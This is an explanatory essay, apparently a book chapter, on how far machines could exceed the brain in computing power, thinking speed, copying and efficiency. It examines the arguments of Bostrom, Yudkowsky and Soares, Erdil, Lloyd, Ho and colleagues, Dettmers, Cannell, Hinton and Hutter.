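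Memory is a tighter constraint than arithmetic. At one byte (eight bits) per synapse, a model of every synapse in the brain would fill 100 to 1,000 terabytes. A Rubin rack has 20.7 terabytes of fast memory, so the model would need about 5 to 48 racks, although one chip might supply enough FLOP/s. Carlsmith reports that when Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain-sized network, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store its connections, so his program had to regenerate the network's anatomy at every step.

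### Hardware without software

A computer with as much processing power as a brain would still need the right program to match a person's abilities. In 2020, Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, performed 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or 400 times Carlsmith's best guess. Nobody had a program that would make it as capable as a person. Either the guess was too low or the right software was missing, and the FLOP/s figures are not enough to determine which.

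Training a model also takes much more computing than using it, because the computer has to run the model over and over. ResNet-152, another picture-sorting network, uses about 10¹⁰ operations on one image but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. A computer may therefore be large enough to run a model that matches a brain but far too small to train it. Training also requires suitable data and a method that leads to the right abilities, and more chips do not guarantee either. Carlsmith says his estimates do not imply that AI will match the brain soon.

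### Ten million times faster?

Adding chips increases total computing power but does not necessarily speed up steps that have to follow one another. For that comparison, several writers start from the fastest rhythm of each device. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sets a peak of about 200 spikes per second for a neuron against about 2 billion clock ticks per second for a processor:

2,000,000,000 ÷ 200 = 10,000,000

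Yudkowsky and Soares make a more cautious argument in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Transistors can switch billions of times per second, while even fast neurons fire about a hundred times per second. Dividing a billion by a hundred again gives an advantage of ten million. They then suppose that reproducing the effect of one spike takes 1,000 transistor operations in a row, which reduces the advantage to 10,000. A machine with that advantage could do a year's thinking in 53 minutes.

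The 1,000 operations happen one after another, but any number of transistors may work in parallel at each step. The figure also covers only what a spike conveys, not the process that determines whether a neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if that process needed well over 1,000 further sequential steps, since biology tends to do things in parallel. They use the number to illustrate what physics allows, and do not claim that any existing AI thinks 10,000 times faster than a person.

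The researcher Ege Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, objects that useful operations take many clock ticks. NVIDIA's A100 chip takes about 30 ticks to fetch a number even from the nearest cache, a small store of fast memory. AI models consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which combine large grids of numbers. Each one takes the A100 at least 4.5 microseconds (millionths of a second), or more than 6,000 ticks, and about 100 microseconds if the chip is to use its arithmetic units efficiently.

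A large language model might have 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that must happen one after the other. Erdil's estimate for producing one piece of text is therefore:

200 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds

At that rate, the model could produce 50 words or parts of words per second. He concluded that AI models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense, and proposed comparing total computing power instead. If every brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, all eight billion human brains together perform 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, about 10,000 times as many as Prometheus.

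Erdil is right that we can't infer thinking speed from clock speed. A single spike is not a thought, so the ratio of ten million would apply to thinking only if brains and machines needed about the same number of sequential steps per thought. But his calculation describes 2024 chips run economically, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares write about what circuits could do.

An engineer who works on AI chips commented under Erdil's post that a designer could avoid the waiting by giving every connection in a model its own multiplier. The engineer estimated that such a machine could run a million times faster than a brain, but that a model with 175 billion connections would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100. Erdil replied that a single chip with 10¹⁵ multipliers would cover about two square kilometres, and the time light takes to cross it would limit the clock to about 300,000 ticks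 per second. That is still 300 times the 1,000 steps per second that the engineer attributed to the brain. The engineer would instead use thousands of smaller chips with separate clocks, but signals between them would also take time. Nobody has built either machine, so the millionfold speedup is speculative.

### How fast can a model write?

Memory sets a more practical limit on today's language models. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all those before it. To produce a token, the chip multiplies numbers that represent the text by the model's parameters, the values adjusted during training. There are too many parameters to keep inside the arithmetic units, so the chip has to fetch them from memory for each token. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can move to or from memory each second, therefore limits how fast the model can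 write.

Take a model that uses 49 billion parameters for each token, stored at one byte each, on a chip that moves 8 terabytes per second:

8,000 billion bytes per second ÷ 49 billion bytes per token ≈ 160 tokens per second

If a token averages three-quarters of an English word, this is about 120 words per second. A person speaking 160 words a minute says 2.7 per second, so the model writes about 45 times faster than the person speaks. The ratio depends on how many words a token represents. In the discussion of his post, Erdil equated 50 tokens with about 20 words, which would reduce the ratio to 24.

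The model in this example corresponds to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026. It has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for any one token, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro inference benchmarks*. Most of the parameters belong to blocks of the network called "experts". Each layer has 384 experts and selects six for each token.

The estimate of one byte per parameter is slightly too high. DeepSeek stores the experts at four bits, or half a byte, per parameter and most other parameters at a full byte. The selected experts account for about 24 billion of the 49 billion active parameters, so each token requires reading about 37 gigabytes, and the limit rises to roughly 215 tokens per second. The bandwidth figure is also out of date. A Rubin processor moves 19.2 terabytes per second, down from the 22 reported at its launch in Tom's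 Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*, which would raise the limit to about 520 tokens per second.

But no single Rubin could run the model, because any expert may be needed for the next token, so all of them have to be in memory. The parameters take up more than 800 gigabytes and a Rubin holds 288, so the model needs at least three chips.

How quickly an answer arrives depends on how the chips divide the model. If each chip holds a different set of layers, every token has to pass through the chips in turn, so the system can serve more people but no single answer arrives sooner. If each chip instead holds a slice of every layer, all the chips can read their slices at once, and their bandwidths add up. A rack of 72 chips moves 1,400 terabytes per second, enough to read 37 gigabytes about 38,000 times each second.

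The rack would produce fewer than 38,000 tokens per second in practice, because chips that share a layer have to exchange partial results before the next layer can start. Suppose they do this twice in each of the model's 61 layers and each exchange takes 5 microseconds, a round number for illustration. The exchanges would then take 610 microseconds per token, compared with 26 for reading the parameters. The rack would produce fewer than 1,600 tokens per second, and faster memory would hardly help.

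Software can get around part of this limit. In speculative decoding, a small add-on module predicts several tokens ahead and the full model checks them in a single pass, which yields several tokens when the predictions are correct. DeepSeek added such a module to V4 Pro in August 2026. Long texts make the limit worse, because the chip must also read stored data about the earlier text.

### Published speeds

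Ordinary users get much lower speeds than these limits allow, mainly because operators use each fetch of the parameters to serve many people at once. NVIDIA reports that one of its racks from the generation before Rubin, running the model Mistral Large 3, gives each user 40 tokens per second while producing more than 5 million tokens per second per megawatt, enough for 125,000 users. Each user gets text at about 11 times the pace of speech, on the same assumption about token length. An operator could serve fewer people at higher speeds, but each token would cost more.

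Hardware designed for speed can generate text much faster. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, an essay on the website of the writer Gwern Branwen, cites a demonstration by the chip company Cerebras in which a Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote 1,500 tokens per second. This is about 420 times the pace of speech and 30 times the rate Erdil calculated. Cerebras builds very large chips that keep memory next to the arithmetic units. Without speculative decoding, and at one byte per parameter, the demonstration would have required moving 105 terabytes of data per second, more than five Rubin processors can move together. The essay argues that engineers could make models run much faster still by shrinking them, running circuits at higher clock speeds or building the parameters permanently into a chip. Its author would not be surprised if a programming task that took 1.5 seconds eventually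 took about 10 milliseconds.

Both speeds come from companies that sell the hardware, and the Cerebras model is smaller and older than the leading models of 2026. The speeds still show that Erdil's 50 tokens per second was not a lasting limit. Current hardware is far from Yudkowsky and Soares's factor of 10,000. Writing at 10,000 times the pace of speech would require about 36,000 tokens per second, or one every 28 microseconds. A model with 61 layers would have less than half a microsecond per layer, while an A100 needs 4.5 microseconds for its shortest matrix multiplication. A machine that fast would need a different design from the GPUs that run most models today.

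Writing speed is also an imperfect measure of thinking speed. Many models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and a model with fewer layers is faster but usually gives worse answers. A fair comparison would measure how long a person and a machine take to reach equally good results, and machines have not always been faster. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue matched the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, but it needed a supercomputer to do so in the time allowed. A comment under Erdil's post points out that programs on ordinary computers needed orders of magnitude more time than the best human players to reach the same standard.

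## What physical limits does computing hardware face?

Physics limits how many bits a machine can erase with a given amount of energy, how much information fits into a given space and how quickly distant parts can exchange signals. Machines therefore have a ceiling, although step 2 of the argument, that they have no bound comparable to the brain's, is often stretched into the claim that they have none. Most of these physical limits lie far above anything engineers can build. The energy that ordinary chips use, the energy and time needed to move data, and the supply of electricity will matter much sooner.

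### The heat from erasing a bit

A computer that erases a bit turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into one. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that the lost information has to go somewhere, and that it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The least heat per erased bit, the Landauer limit, is:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the limit is:

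1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

A computer running on 20 watts, a common round figure for the brain's power use, could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Cooling the machine reduces the energy needed to erase each bit, but the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the cooling saves.

A computer can avoid giving off this heat by not erasing anything. The physicist Seth Lloyd (2000) illustrates this in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* with two operations. An AND operation takes two bits and returns 1 only if both are 1. A result of 0 could have come from any of three pairs, so the operation loses information and must give off heat. A NOT operation, which swaps 0 and 1, loses no information and so has no minimum heat output. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a computer can carry out any computation using only operations that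 it can undo.

One such operation is the Toffoli gate, which takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. The gate leaves those two unchanged, so applying it again restores the original bits.

A reversible computer has to store its intermediate results or run part of the calculation backwards to clear them. It also has to correct errors, and erasing each erroneous bit dissipates at least kT ln 2 of energy. Engineers have built reversible electronic circuits that waste considerably less energy than ordinary ones, but commercial processors are not reversible. The Landauer limit therefore sets a minimum energy use for the chips that companies now sell, but not for computation in general.

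### A one-kilogram computer

Lloyd asked how much computing physics would allow in a machine with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. For speed he used a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin. A quantum system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a clearly distinguishable state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. It can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. Lloyd supposed that the computer could use all the energy in its mass, which is mc², or 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules:

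2 × 9.0 × 10¹⁶ ÷ (3.14 × 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second

Splitting the machine into more parts does not raise the total number of operations it can perform per second. If a thousand logic gates share the energy that one gate had, each runs a thousandth as fast.

For memory, the physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a bound on the information that a region of radius R and energy E can hold:

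bits ≤ 2πRE ÷ (ħc ln 2)

In this formula, c is the speed of light. A kilogram within a radius of 5 centimetres could hold at most about 10⁴² bits. Lloyd's estimate for a litre is far lower, about 2 × 10³¹ bits, because he calculated how many bits radiation with that much energy would hold. Matter reaches the Bekenstein bound only as a black hole. A one-kilogram black hole would have a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres, hold 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits and evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

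Lloyd did not offer this computer as a design. Its memory would be at roughly a billion degrees, and he compares it to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the power output of the Sun.

Lloyd also considered ordinary matter, with one bit stored on each atomic nucleus. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ nuclei, and each bit could change about 10¹⁵ times per second, which gives 10⁴⁰ operations per second. If a floating-point operation took 10,000 of these single-bit operations, the kilogram would still perform 10³⁶ FLOP/s, or 10²¹ times Carlsmith's best guess for matching a brain. But getting data in and out would be a severe problem. Even with only 10²³ bits, reading the memory one bit at a time at 10¹² bits per second would take thousands of years. Lloyd calculated what known physics permits,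 and his figures are no evidence that anybody could build a computer that comes close.

### How large can a fast machine be?

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A spike takes roughly 1 to 10 milliseconds to cross the brain along its faster fibres. Light covers 300 to 3,000 kilometres in that time, so a machine as wide as a country could exchange signals between its far ends as quickly as a brain does. Light in a glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of its vacuum speed, which reduces the distance to 200 to 2,000 kilometres.

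The permitted size shrinks if the machine also has to be faster than a brain. A machine that takes its steps 10,000 times faster must also send signals across itself 10,000 times faster if its parts are to stay as closely coordinated as a brain's:

greatest width = speed of light × brain's crossing time ÷ speed-up

| Speed relative to a brain | Greatest width |
|---|---|
| The same | 300–3,000 kilometres |
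| 1,000 times | 300 metres–3 kilometres |
| 10,000 times | 30–300 metres |
| 1,000,000 times | 30 centimetres–3 metres |
| 10,000,000 times | 3–30 centimetres |

The machine could fill a large building at Yudkowsky and Soares's factor of 10,000, but it would have to fit on a desk at Bostrom's factor of ten million. The real size limits are smaller, because switches and memory also delay signals.

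A larger machine would still work, but its distant parts would have to do more on their own between messages. In Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, an extreme case, each bit could flip roughly ten billion times while a signal crossed ten centimetres, so most of the work would have to be local. Nobody knows how closely coordinated the parts of an intelligent machine must be. The speed of light hardly limits the machine's size if its work can be split into nearly independent pieces, but if every step depends on the whole machine, a larger one can take fewer steps per second. Brains face the same trade-off more severely, since light is ten million times faster than a spike travelling at 30 metres per second.

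### How efficient can ordinary chips become?

Almost all processors use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor) technology, in which a transistor loses most of its stored energy as heat each time it switches. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far this technology can improve. They considered arithmetic on 4-bit numbers, which needs the least energy of the formats that AI developers find useful, and added up two costs:

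energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

The first term covers transistors, where Q is the heat from one switch and N is the number of switches per operation. Q has to be well above the Landauer limit because a transistor that stored only that much energy would often flip by accident. Ho and colleagues allow Q to range from 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules. A circuit for multiplying 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch at a time, but real chips also need circuits to direct the work, so N could be anywhere from 30 to 3,000.

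The second term is for wires, which take up charge whenever a signal changes. C is the charge that a metre of wire takes up per volt, L is the average length of a wire and V is the voltage. The number of wires is assumed to equal the number of switches. With the middle value of each range, on a logarithmic scale, the sum is:

(1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ × 300) + (6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ × 4.9 × 10⁻⁸ × 300 × 0.06) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules

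This would allow about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, with transistors and wires contributing about equally. Ho and colleagues' simulation of the full ranges gave a lower central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵, because an unfavourable value in one term outweighs a favourable value in the other. At that efficiency, each operation would still use about 70,000 times the Landauer energy for one bit.

For 16-bit numbers, Ho and colleagues divide the estimate by 16, because the size of a simple multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits. The result is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule. NVIDIA's H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹², which leaves room for roughly a 200-fold improvement, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 40-fold to 1,000-fold. Ho and colleagues cite a trend in which the efficiency of AI chips doubled every 2.7 years. At that pace, chips would reach a 200-fold improvement in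 about 21 years, around 2044.

Little of it seems to have gone by 2026. In September, Epoch AI put the power capacity of Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts. Together with its earlier projection of 1.1 million H100-equivalents for the site, that implies about 1.2 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. Colossus 2 has newer chips than the H100, but its figure is slightly lower, partly because a site also has to power its networks and other equipment.

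The estimate applies only to conventional CMOS chips. Ho and colleagues exclude reversible circuits, analogue computing, optical links, carbon nanotubes and designs that compute inside memory. Any of these might exceed the limit, but none has replaced the conventional processor.

### Moving data and removing heat

Arithmetic is only a small part of what a chip spends energy on. In the figures that Ho and colleagues collected, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule), and fetching a single bit from main memory takes about 5. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore costs:

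16 bits × 5 picojoules = 80 picojoules

That is more than 500 times the energy of the arithmetic. Sending a bit from one chip to another takes 1 to 10 picojoules. Designers save energy by using each number many times once it arrives, but a program that keeps needing new data gains little from better arithmetic circuits.

Smaller transistors take less energy to switch, but they do not solve the problem, because the charge that a centimetre of wire takes up hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. Wires have probably become the largest source of heat in modern chips. Computers thus have a wiring problem too, but it mainly involves energy and delay, whereas a growing brain runs out of room for its fibres.

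Stacking circuits in layers would shorten the wires, but heat from the inner layers would have to escape through the outer ones. An H100 gives off 700 watts from a chip of about 8 square centimetres, or about 86 watts per square centimetre. The brain gives off about a hundredth of a watt per cubic centimetre. Engineers can space chips further apart, but signals then travel further and use more energy. Heat therefore limits how densely computing can be packed much more than it limits the total amount.

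### Electricity and chips

Colossus 2's 946 megawatts would supply about 47 million brains at 20 watts each. Electricity is still a small part of the cost of AI computing. Ho and colleagues estimate that running an H100 for five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's price in August 2023. If chips became cheap enough, electricity would be the larger expense, and its price would limit how cheap computing could become. Even if chips were free and ran at their efficiency limit, a dollar's worth of electricity would pay for about 10²² 16-bit operations.

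In the near term, getting power and permission to build matters more than the price. On 1 November 2026, shortly before the American midterm elections, SemiAnalysis described the data centres planned for 2027 as largely secure and those planned for 2028 as less so. It considered a prolonged freeze on permits in Texas the biggest single risk to construction in the United States. Chip supply also limits the pace, because few companies can make the most advanced processors and a new factory takes years to build. These obstacles can delay a larger machine for years, but money and political decisions can remove them, which is not true of the speed of light or the Landauer limit.

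### Has hardware progress nearly ended?

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, expects computing hardware to reach its practical limits very soon. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he argued that neither superintelligence nor artificial general intelligence (AGI) is coming. He defines AGI as a system that can do everything people can, including physical work.

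Dettmers starts his argument with the difficulty of moving data. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient but help memory much less, because a larger memory is also further from the circuits that use it. A processor's larger caches, for example, use the same technology as its smallest one but are slower because signals have further to travel. Dettmers says a manufacturer could easily put far more arithmetic circuits on a chip, but the memory could not supply them with data fast enough.

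He then claims that GPUs, the processors that run most AI, reached their best performance for the money around 2018. Later gains came from improvements that manufacturers can make only once, such as dedicated circuits for matrix multiplication, faster memory and shorter number formats. Going from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4 gave large gains, but his research on number formats suggests that going further only trades one kind of efficiency for another. Better ways of connecting chips within a rack would help until 2026 or 2027.

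Dettmers also argued that each equal step of progress in AI takes a multiple of the computing used for the previous step. While chips improved exponentially, the cost to developers stayed roughly steady. Without better chips, the cost grows exponentially, and he expected scaling to last "maybe one, maybe two more years". He thought a superintelligence could not keep the trend going because little would remain for it to improve.

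Price data count against Dettmers's date of 2018. According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016, adjusted for inflation, but performs about 200 times as well, making it about 37 times as cost-effective. NVIDIA also charges a relatively high margin, so prices could fall without any advance in physics. Dettmers could reply that much of the 37-fold gain came from the one-off improvements he lists, and a comparison between 2016 and the present cannot show how many of those remain.

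Dan Fu, of the University of California, San Diego, and the computing company Together AI, replied that developers waste most of their hardware's capacity. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument. Large training runs often achieve only about 20% of the chips' peak arithmetic speed, and systems answering users often achieve less than 10%. Full use of the chips would make training five times faster and might speed up answers more than tenfold. The models of the time had also been trained on older hardware, so they did not reflect what the newest clusters could do.

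These are upper limits because the arithmetic units often stand idle, and Dettmers gives the reason: data arrive too slowly. He and Fu debated this point in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), where Dettmers stressed the von Neumann bottleneck, the narrow path between a computer's memory and its processor. Better software can reduce the waiting by reusing data, but moving data still takes time. Fu's gains are also finite, because a chip cannot exceed its peak speed.

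Hardware released since Dettmers's essay suggests that progress has not ended. NVIDIA's Rubin has more than twice the memory bandwidth of the previous generation. Dettmers had allowed for better memory, but this gain fits awkwardly with his view that memory is the main constraint. Ho and colleagues' 200-fold margin also suggests that he expects improvement to end too early, at least for energy efficiency. His claims that improvement cannot go on forever and will become more expensive are better supported. Even if he is right about chips, builders can buy more of them. Step 2 also concerns what machines can become at any cost, whereas Dettmers writes largely about what will be worth paying for.

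### Is the brain already near the limit?

If the brain were already as efficient as physics allows, machines would have less room to do better. Yudkowsky has argued that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature, because the brain has to pump so many ions after each spike.

Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, rejects this figure. The Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, but in his view a synapse does something closer to multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a total. It does so with continuously varying signals, which takes orders of magnitude more energy than flipping a switch. The brain also uses energy to send the results along its wiring. Taking all this into account, Cannell thinks the brain's efficiency is close to the best that any conventional, irreversible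 computer could achieve. As further evidence, he points out that chipmakers are approaching the limits of miniaturisation but have not matched the brain's efficiency.

The disagreement is largely about what counts as one operation. By Carlsmith's figures, between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses each second, so a 20-watt brain uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 2 × 10⁻¹² joules per arriving spike. That is at least seven million times the Landauer energy. If a synapse only erased one bit each time a spike arrived, the brain would be even more wasteful than Yudkowsky claims.

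Ho and colleagues' estimate is a fairer comparison because it includes reliable switches and wires. At their limit, a 4-bit operation would take about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, and they note that 4 bits is in line with estimates of the brain's precision. If one such operation could do the work of one arriving spike, the best possible CMOS chip would be 100 to 10,000 times more efficient than the brain. If it took 100 operations, the top of Carlsmith's range, the chip would be somewhere between equally efficient and 100 times more efficient. Cannell could therefore be right about conventional chips, but the evidence does not establish it. He sets reversible computing aside as impractical in the near future. A writer called DaemonicSigil then challenged his efficiency claims, and Cannell partly responded in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*.

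The answer matters less for step 2 than either side's tone suggests. The first commenter on Cannell's post objected that a superintelligence could simply be a brain the size of a factory. Another recalled a comparison between birds and jet planes, in which birds may use less energy per mile but jets fly faster and carry passengers. Cannell had conceded that energy would not be a tight constraint on early AGI, though he expected its share of the cost to grow. He also expects machines to surpass people. He aims his efficiency argument at Yudkowsky's prediction that an AI could improve itself by many orders of magnitude within days, where it has more force because building a factory takes longer than rewriting a program.

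The factory has a ceiling too. If every chip at a 946-megawatt site reached Ho and colleagues' limit, and all the power went to the chips, the site would perform:

9.46 × 10⁸ watts × 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule ≈ 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP/s

On Carlsmith's best guess, this would be enough for 270 million brains. If matching one brain takes 10²¹ FLOP/s, which he thinks unlikely, it would be enough for only 270, and at 2026 efficiency the same site could match about one. Machines therefore do have a ceiling on total computing power, but it is much higher than the brain's, probably by a factor of millions at a single site. A machine that also has to be very fast and closely coordinated has much less room to grow.

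## Do more speed, copies and hardware add up to more intelligence?

More computing power lets a machine think faster, run more copies of itself and use larger models. All three get more work done, but none guarantees better ideas. Extra speed and more copies help enormously with some tasks and hardly at all with others. By late 2026, machines had surpassed human experts mainly on tasks whose results are easy to check.

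Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than chimpanzees. Bostrom thought any of the three could eventually build the other two.

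### A very fast dog

Vinge doubted that any increase in speed would let a dog's mind reach a human insight. The computer scientist Toby Walsh later used the same example to argue that an intelligence explosion is far from inevitable. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Walsh's point is that no increase in thinking speed would let a dog beat a decent human chess player.

Speed cannot supply a missing ability, but the objection is weaker against a machine that starts with human abilities. Suppose a machine could do whatever a good mathematician can do, a thousand times faster. It might never have a thought that the mathematician couldn't have, but it would do a thousand years of work in one. Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the website of If Anyone Builds It that a strong advantage in only one or two respects may be decisive. They point out that the Spanish conquistadors dominated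 other peoples without having different brains.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI theorist Marcus Hutter separated speed from intelligence by asking what happens when a thinker and its surroundings run at different rates. He concluded that if both speed up equally, nothing changes from the thinker's point of view. If only the thinker speeds up, it can consider each observation for longer, and its decisions should improve. But it also receives less new information per hour of thought, which may limit what it can do. A detective with a year to think between two clues would probably learn all they could from the first long before the second arrived.

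Hutter also notes that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. Whatever separates the two species, it is something other than speed.

### How much room is there above human experts?

Some tasks leave no room to improve on human performance. Hutter's example is noughts and crosses, where a child who has learned the best strategy can hold any machine to a draw. Chess also has a best strategy, which is to follow every line of play to the end, but no computer can do that in practice, so chess programs can keep improving without ever reaching perfection. Hutter's formal measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight, also has a maximum. He doubts that people are close to it but cannot rule it out.

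Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) draws on research on human expertise to address this question. It considers the argument that the world's unpredictability limits how much intelligence is useful. Small errors grow as a forecaster looks further ahead, so a longer forecast may need exponentially more data and computing. Sotala accepts that such limits exist but thinks people are well short of them.

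His main evidence comes from forecasting tournaments that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to run. The best volunteers, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, outperformed professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing, the superforecasters scored 0.25 by the end of the first year, against 0.37 for other participants. A year later the superforecasters had reached 0.07. They were also more accurate about events 300 days away than other participants were about events 100 days away. Some of them spent only a few hours a day on many different questions, so forecasting further ahead did not seem to require exponentially more effort.

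People can also typically simulate only about three causes and six steps in their heads, while computer models can handle thousands of variables. But extra memory chips would not be enough to give a machine this advantage, because human working memory may depend on how well the brain separates relevant from irrelevant information. Sotala treats this as more a software problem than a hardware one.

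The room for improvement probably differs between fields. Weather forecasters and chess masters become true experts because they get quick, clear feedback, whereas stockbrokers and parole officers mostly do not. In long-range political forecasting, Tetlock's experts did no better than ordinary newspaper readers. A more capable mind might find patterns there that people miss, as meteorologists did when they turned weather forecasting from guesswork into a science, but there may be no patterns to find.

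### Copies that share what they learn

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, argues that digital minds have an advantage because identical copies can pool what they learn, however fast each one thinks. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the strengths of the connections between its units. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (Hinton, 2023) describes thousands of identical copies training on different data. Each copy computes how it would change its weights, and all of them then adopt the average change.

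People cannot do this because no two brains have the same wiring, so the strength of a synapse in one brain is useless to another. Hinton calls computation that depends on one particular piece of hardware "mortal" because "it dies with the hardware" (quoted in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, 2024). A teacher has to put knowledge into sentences, and the student's brain has to find its own way to reproduce it.

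Hinton's figures for the difference come from talks. A sentence carries about 100 bits, according to a viewer's notes on one lecture, *Hinton: language as a modelling medium and mortal computation*. Copies with a trillion weights exchange about a trillion bits each time they average their changes, he said in an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. The ratio is:

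1,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 100 bits per sentence = 10,000,000,000 sentences

A person who spoke one sentence every five seconds, day and night, would need about 1,600 years to say 10 billion sentences. In his abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton calls digital minds "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information". He gives this as one reason why large chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person.

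But a trillion bits of weight changes do not contain a trillion bits of knowledge. The changes from different copies overlap, and each also contains noise from the particular examples that copy saw. If this noise is independent between copies, averaging reduces it by a factor of the square root of the number of copies. A hundred copies cut the noise by a factor of ten, and ten thousand cut it by a factor of a hundred. Once the noise is small, the changes from further copies mostly repeat information from the others. Training also consists of many steps, each of which starts from the result of the last.

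Sharing weights therefore helps most when the copies start out identical, average their changes often and have plenty of different data to learn from. Copies that train separately for a long time may store the same knowledge in different places, and averaging their weights can then destroy that knowledge. Copies don't automatically pool their experience when a company puts them to work, because their weights usually stay fixed in use. Copies working on the same project exchange text instead, much as people do, but faster.

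Copying is valuable even without shared learning. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that an operator can duplicate a system together with its memories, pause it and start more copies whenever there is work for them. Starting another copy of a trained model requires only spare hardware, not the many years it takes to train another physicist.

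### When thinking is no longer the slow part

Research involves waiting as well as thinking, for instance while cells grow or a training run finishes. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s)

Here w is the share of the original time spent waiting, and s is how many times faster the rest becomes. Take a project of 100 days, of which 90 go on thinking and 10 on waiting for experiments:

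| Speed of thought | Days thinking | Days waiting | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 90 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 times faster | 9 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 100 times faster | 0.9 | 10 | 9.2 |
| 10,000 times faster | 0.009 | 10 | 9.99 |

The first tenfold increase in thinking speed makes the project more than five times faster, but a further thousandfold increase less than doubles that speed. However fast the machine thinks, the project still takes at least ten days, so the overall speed-up can never exceed tenfold. Genewein and colleagues therefore list real time among the limits on any superintelligence. If nobody can simulate an organism or an economy precisely enough, the machine has to wait and observe the real one.

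But a better researcher may shorten the wait by needing fewer experiments, running several at once or replacing some with simulations. Cutting the wait from ten days to five would raise the maximum speedup from ten times to twenty. Amdahl's law limits what speed alone can achieve, so good judgement about which experiments to run becomes more valuable as thinking gets faster.

Copies run into a similar limit, because they help only with work that can be divided. A hundred copies can check a hundred chapters at once, but they barely speed up a proof in which every step depends on the one before. Identical copies are also likely to make the same mistakes, so agreement among a thousand may be little better evidence than one copy's answer. Hutter sees no clear link between the number of individuals making a decision and the intelligence of the outcome. Ant colonies seem cleverer than single ants,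 but it is not obvious how far this generalises. Genewein and colleagues agree that running more instances does not make any one of them more intelligent, though they think a large organisation of them might be much more capable than its members.

### Problems that stay hard on any computer

For some problems, the work grows so quickly with the size of the problem that better hardware makes little difference. Suppose the only known method is to try every combination of *n* yes-or-no choices. There are 2ⁿ combinations, so each extra choice doubles the work. If one computer can handle 50 choices in a day, a computer a million times faster can handle about 70, because a million is roughly 2²⁰. A million copies running in parallel would do no better. Hutter points out that it is easy to design a game that no computer could play perfectly, even if it used all the matter in the accessible universe.

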